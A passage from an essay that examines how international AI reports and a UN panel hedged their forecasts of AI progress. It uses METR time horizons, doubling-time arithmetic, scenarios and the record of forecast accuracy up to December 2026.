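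The January report also gives less detail about the disagreement among experts. The interim report's highlights described how strongly each camp held its view, with some experts thinking a slowdown "by far most likely". The January summary says only that experts variously support the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The chapter adds that expert opinion and the available evidence "support each of these trajectories". The evidence may not rule out any of these three incompatible trajectories, but it can hardly support them all equally. Neither report defines "slow" or "rapid", so it is hard to say what would have counted against either.

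In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues instead reported a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They did not extend the trend into the future, so they needed no "if". They made one generalisation, that similar trends may apply in other fields, and hedged it by adding that AI systems performed worse there and that the evidence was less robust.

The February 2026 report has the most hedges. Bengio and colleagues write that progress by 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. They give a reason for the slow case and for the fast one, and add that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. But in their list of key developments, near the front, they write that AI agents can now "reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer half an hour. That claim rests on an 80 per cent success rate, which they say is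 probably too low for many workplaces to let AI work alone.

The same chapter gives two very different projections for the computing power used in the largest training runs. In one, it could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in the other, roughly 3,000-fold if growth of five times a year continued. Three years of such growth gives 125 and five years gives 3,125, so the two projections may start or end at different dates. The chapter doesn't explain the difference, and a reader could quote either figure.

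The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses firmer wording, but not consistently. One chapter of its July 2026 report states that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities", while another describes progress as "potentially accelerating". The report's list of possible future trajectories is a single sequence, from larger models in the short term to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. It mentions shortages of energy and good data, but no future in which these shortages stop progress. The only remaining sign of disagreement is a remark that "some forecasters" expect AI to speed up its own development, and the Panel doesn't say what the others expect.

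### How the task time horizon works

The last three reports all rely on the task time horizon, a measure developed by METR, the organisation that also investigated the Hugging Face incident. It works roughly like this:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of software and research tasks while METR times them.
2. AI systems attempt the same tasks.
3. METR estimates how an AI system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it reaches a chosen level, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

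An AI system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may need only minutes for each.

A minister can picture a two-hour task more easily than an amount of computing power, but time horizons are also easier to misread. The February 2026 report gives the best 50 per cent time horizon of 2025 as 2.5 hours, but the 80 per cent horizon as only 20 to 30 minutes. Both figures are correct, but each alone gives a very different impression of what AI can do. Success also falls quickly as tasks get longer. According to Bengio and colleagues, models that complete half of the 2.5-hour tasks complete fewer than a quarter of the four-hour ones.

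The human times have a weakness too, since they may understate how long a hard task would take a typical professional. A review of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another in eight, its length is four hours, even if a third person gives up or runs out of time after eight hours.

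Long tasks are also scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an updated set of tasks that still includes relatively few the newest models cannot complete. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which AI systems made most of their progress in 2025. A model that happens to be good at three or four of these tasks can therefore score much higher. The same commenter wonders whether odd failures on tasks of under a minute lower some models' 80 per cent time horizons.

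Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Another test, WeirdML, gives a similar doubling time of about five months but time horizons almost four times as long. This suggests that the measure is a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how capable it is. Even the pace may not hold for ordinary work, because the test tasks lack what Bengio and colleagues call "messy" features, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

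### What "soon" means in months

The UN Panel's executive summary says that if AI agents keep improving at the same pace, they will "soon" be able to do work that takes a programmer days or even weeks. The preceding sentence gives that pace as a doubling every four to seven months. But the summary omits the length of the tasks that AI could complete at the time, so readers can't work out when "soon" is.

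In the February 2026 report, AI agents complete half-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. An 8-hour task is 16 times as long, or four doublings. A 40-hour task, about a week's work, is 80 times as long, or a little over six doublings. If task length doubles every four months from February 2026, agents reach a day's work in 16 months and a week's work in about 25 (March 2028). If it doubles every seven months, they reach a day's work in 28 months and a week's work in about 44 (October 2029). Two weeks' work, the least that "weeks" can mean, would take 29 months at the faster rate or 51 at the slower one.

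Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law on AI agents that can do a day's work unsupervised. The law would come eight months too late at the faster rate and four months early at the slower rate. A reader told only that such agents will arrive "soon" could not tell whether the law would be in time.

The starting point also matters. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, available by late February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50 per cent success and just over an hour at 80 per cent, so the half-hour figure in the February report was out of date within weeks. The next table gives the number of months from February 2026 for each starting point, at doubling times of four and seven months.

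| Starting point | Success rate | Months to an 8-hour task | Months to a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (February 2026 report) | 80% | 16 or 28 | 25 or 44 |
| 63 minutes (METR, Claude Opus 4.6) | 80% | 12 or 21 | 21 or 37 |
| 2.5 hours (February 2026 report) | 50% | 7 or 12 | 16 or 28 |
| 14.5 hours (METR, Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% | Already reached | 6 or 10 |

Whether "soon" was accurate depends more on the success rate than on the doubling time. At a 50 per cent success rate, the best AI system could already do nearly two days' work five months before the UN Panel wrote "soon", so the word was too cautious. At 80 per cent, the February report's figures put a week's work about two to four years away, and most people wouldn't call four years soon. The Panel doesn't mention either success rate in its executive summary or in the caption of its chart of time horizons.

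The range of four to seven months is also misleading because it merges an earlier rate with a more recent one. A chart later in the UN report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months until October 2024 and 4.6 months since then. A careful official might read the range as uncertainty about a single rate and settle on the middle, about five and a half months. Because the trend got faster, anyone planning for the next two years should give more weight to the lower end. The members could have written "every seven months at first, and every four or five months recently", which would have been clearer and hardly longer.

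The delay between an AI capability and its effects varies, so even a correct date for the capability isn't enough to predict when its effects will arrive. Bengio and colleagues note that coding assistants came into wide use within one to four years of their release, while medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. A health minister and a labour minister who accept the same date for when AI can do week-long tasks could therefore have very different amounts of time to prepare.

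### Scenarios and forecasts in February 2026

In the foreword to the February 2026 report, Bengio says that it uses new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. The OECD's four scenarios describe what AI systems could be like in 2030:

- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but still makes things up and needs a lot of help.
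- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks on a computer, but cannot robustly learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI is like an expert collaborator and completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can pursue broad strategic goals.

Each scenario includes an explanation of how it could happen and a historical comparison. One comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. These descriptions are more informative than "slow" or "extremely rapid" because an official can check which one AI most resembles in 2028 and whether the causes of a slowdown have appeared.

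Bengio and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, however. They call all four plausible and give them similar amounts of space, so a reader may well assume that each has about a one-in-four chance. The executive summary then combines the first two into "slow or plateau", although AI keeps improving in one and stops improving in the other. An expert could think a slowdown fairly likely and a plateau almost impossible.

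The third scenario also seems to conflict with the chapter's own projection. If current rates continue, the scenario has AI doing a month's work in 2030, while the projection for software engineering is "multiple days". The difference may arise because "by 2030" can mean the start or the end of the year. Starting from half an hour in February 2026 and doubling every seven months, AI would reach about 52 hours at the start of 2030 and about 156 hours, roughly a working month, at the end.

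Numbers preserved more of the disagreement over whether AI could speed up its own development. In a pilot study that the chapter cites, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among experts in forecasting AI and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The phrase "experts disagree" would have left out that both groups thought this unlikely. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so a minister also learns to watch for that capability.

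A numerical forecast can be shown to be wrong, which is an advantage over wording such as "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would solve 55 per cent of a set of problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 88 per cent. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast for 2030 was clearly much too low.

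A median shows little about the uncertainty around it. An expert who is almost certain that AI will score between 70 and 80 per cent in 2030 and one who would not be surprised by either 40 or 100 might both answer 75. The February chapter gives the median of the experts' answers on FrontierMath but not their spread. It would have been more useful to print the scores that the experts thought had a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of being exceeded. The executive summary's passage on future progress includes none of these forecasts, so a minister who read only the summary would have seen progress described in words, without the figures.

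### What had happened by December 2026

Progress did not slow in 2026. The UN Panel's chart already showed that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from about 40 tests, had risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and more than the earlier trend implied.

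METR's evidence from that month concerns the fastest path in the February report. After examining internal data at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, which Bengio and colleagues had given as an example of how progress could "accelerate dramatically". The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from publication. The estimated speed-up is also smaller than the threefold acceleration in the pilot study, but that study's forecasters had given acceleration low odds because they were unsure even whether the pace would rise or fall.

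Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, including figures published in March 2025 for what AI would achieve by the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

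Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent for FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7. Forecasters underestimated scores on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points, and on a test of simple computer tasks by almost 13 after a later correction. Their one-year forecasts were therefore reasonably accurate, and their large errors were underestimates.

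Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with AI 2027, a scenario of extremely rapid progress that they had helped to write. On the measures they could quantify, AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75 per cent in July 2026. Progress was faster than most experts expected but slower than in one of the best-known fast scenarios.

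These results should make governments somewhat more suspicious of cautious forecasts, but not in proportion to the number of forecasters who were wrong. The forecasters were all predicting the same events, so if AI progresses faster than expected, hundreds of them are wrong together, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds. Many also relied on similar trends, so they could all overestimate progress in the next 18 months if investment falls.

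### Was "slow or plateau" too cautious?

The sentence in the February 2026 report covers the period up to 2030 and allows for progress to stall, continue or accelerate. One fast year does not refute it, since progress could still stall in 2028. A range this wide is almost impossible to prove wrong, so it deserves little credit when events fall inside it.

The writers had good reasons to mention a slowdown. Bengio and colleagues describe companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on uncertain returns while many of their customers struggled to use AI well. If revenue disappointed investors, spending and growth in computing power could both fall sharply. Bengio and colleagues also point out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as its size predicted. AI's continued improvement in 2026 did not remove these risks, and leaving them out would have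 made the report's claim sound more certain.

The sentence doesn't indicate how likely each path was, as the climate panel's calibrated language would have done. Its readers should also have changed their minds during the year, and probabilities would have helped them do so. Suppose a minister gave each of the three paths a one in three chance in February. Progress as fast as that of 2026 might have had a 30 per cent chance if a slowdown was coming before 2030, 60 per cent if current rates were going to continue, and 90 per cent if progress was going to accelerate. By December the minister should put the chance of a slowdown at about 17 per cent, of continued progress at 33 and of acceleration at 50. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion that a slowdown became less likely and remained worth planning for doesn't depend on them.

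The phrase "current rates" is more open to the charge of undue caution. The February report uses a doubling time of seven months, an average over six years. But four months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that the 50 per cent time horizon grew from 18 minutes to over two hours in one year. That is almost a sevenfold increase, or a doubling about every four and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, puts the more recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months.

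The writers' projection is partly defensible because they based it on 80 per cent success, the more relevant standard for practical work. At that level, the reported time horizon grew more slowly, from under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year. This is consistent with a doubling time of about seven months, though a starting point well under ten minutes would imply a faster one. *METR Time Horizons* also notes that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons had historically grown together and that measurement noise may have inflated the recent 50 per cent figures, in which case the slower rate was the safer one to use.

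But readers of the February report could not judge this, because the report gives the 50 per cent figure only in a technical supplement and never mentions that the figure's growth had recently sped up. "Continue at current rates" sounds like the middle of the range. If the recent rate was the true one, the phrase described something closer to the slow end, and a government that planned for the middle would have been more than a year and a half late in expecting AI to handle week-long tasks.
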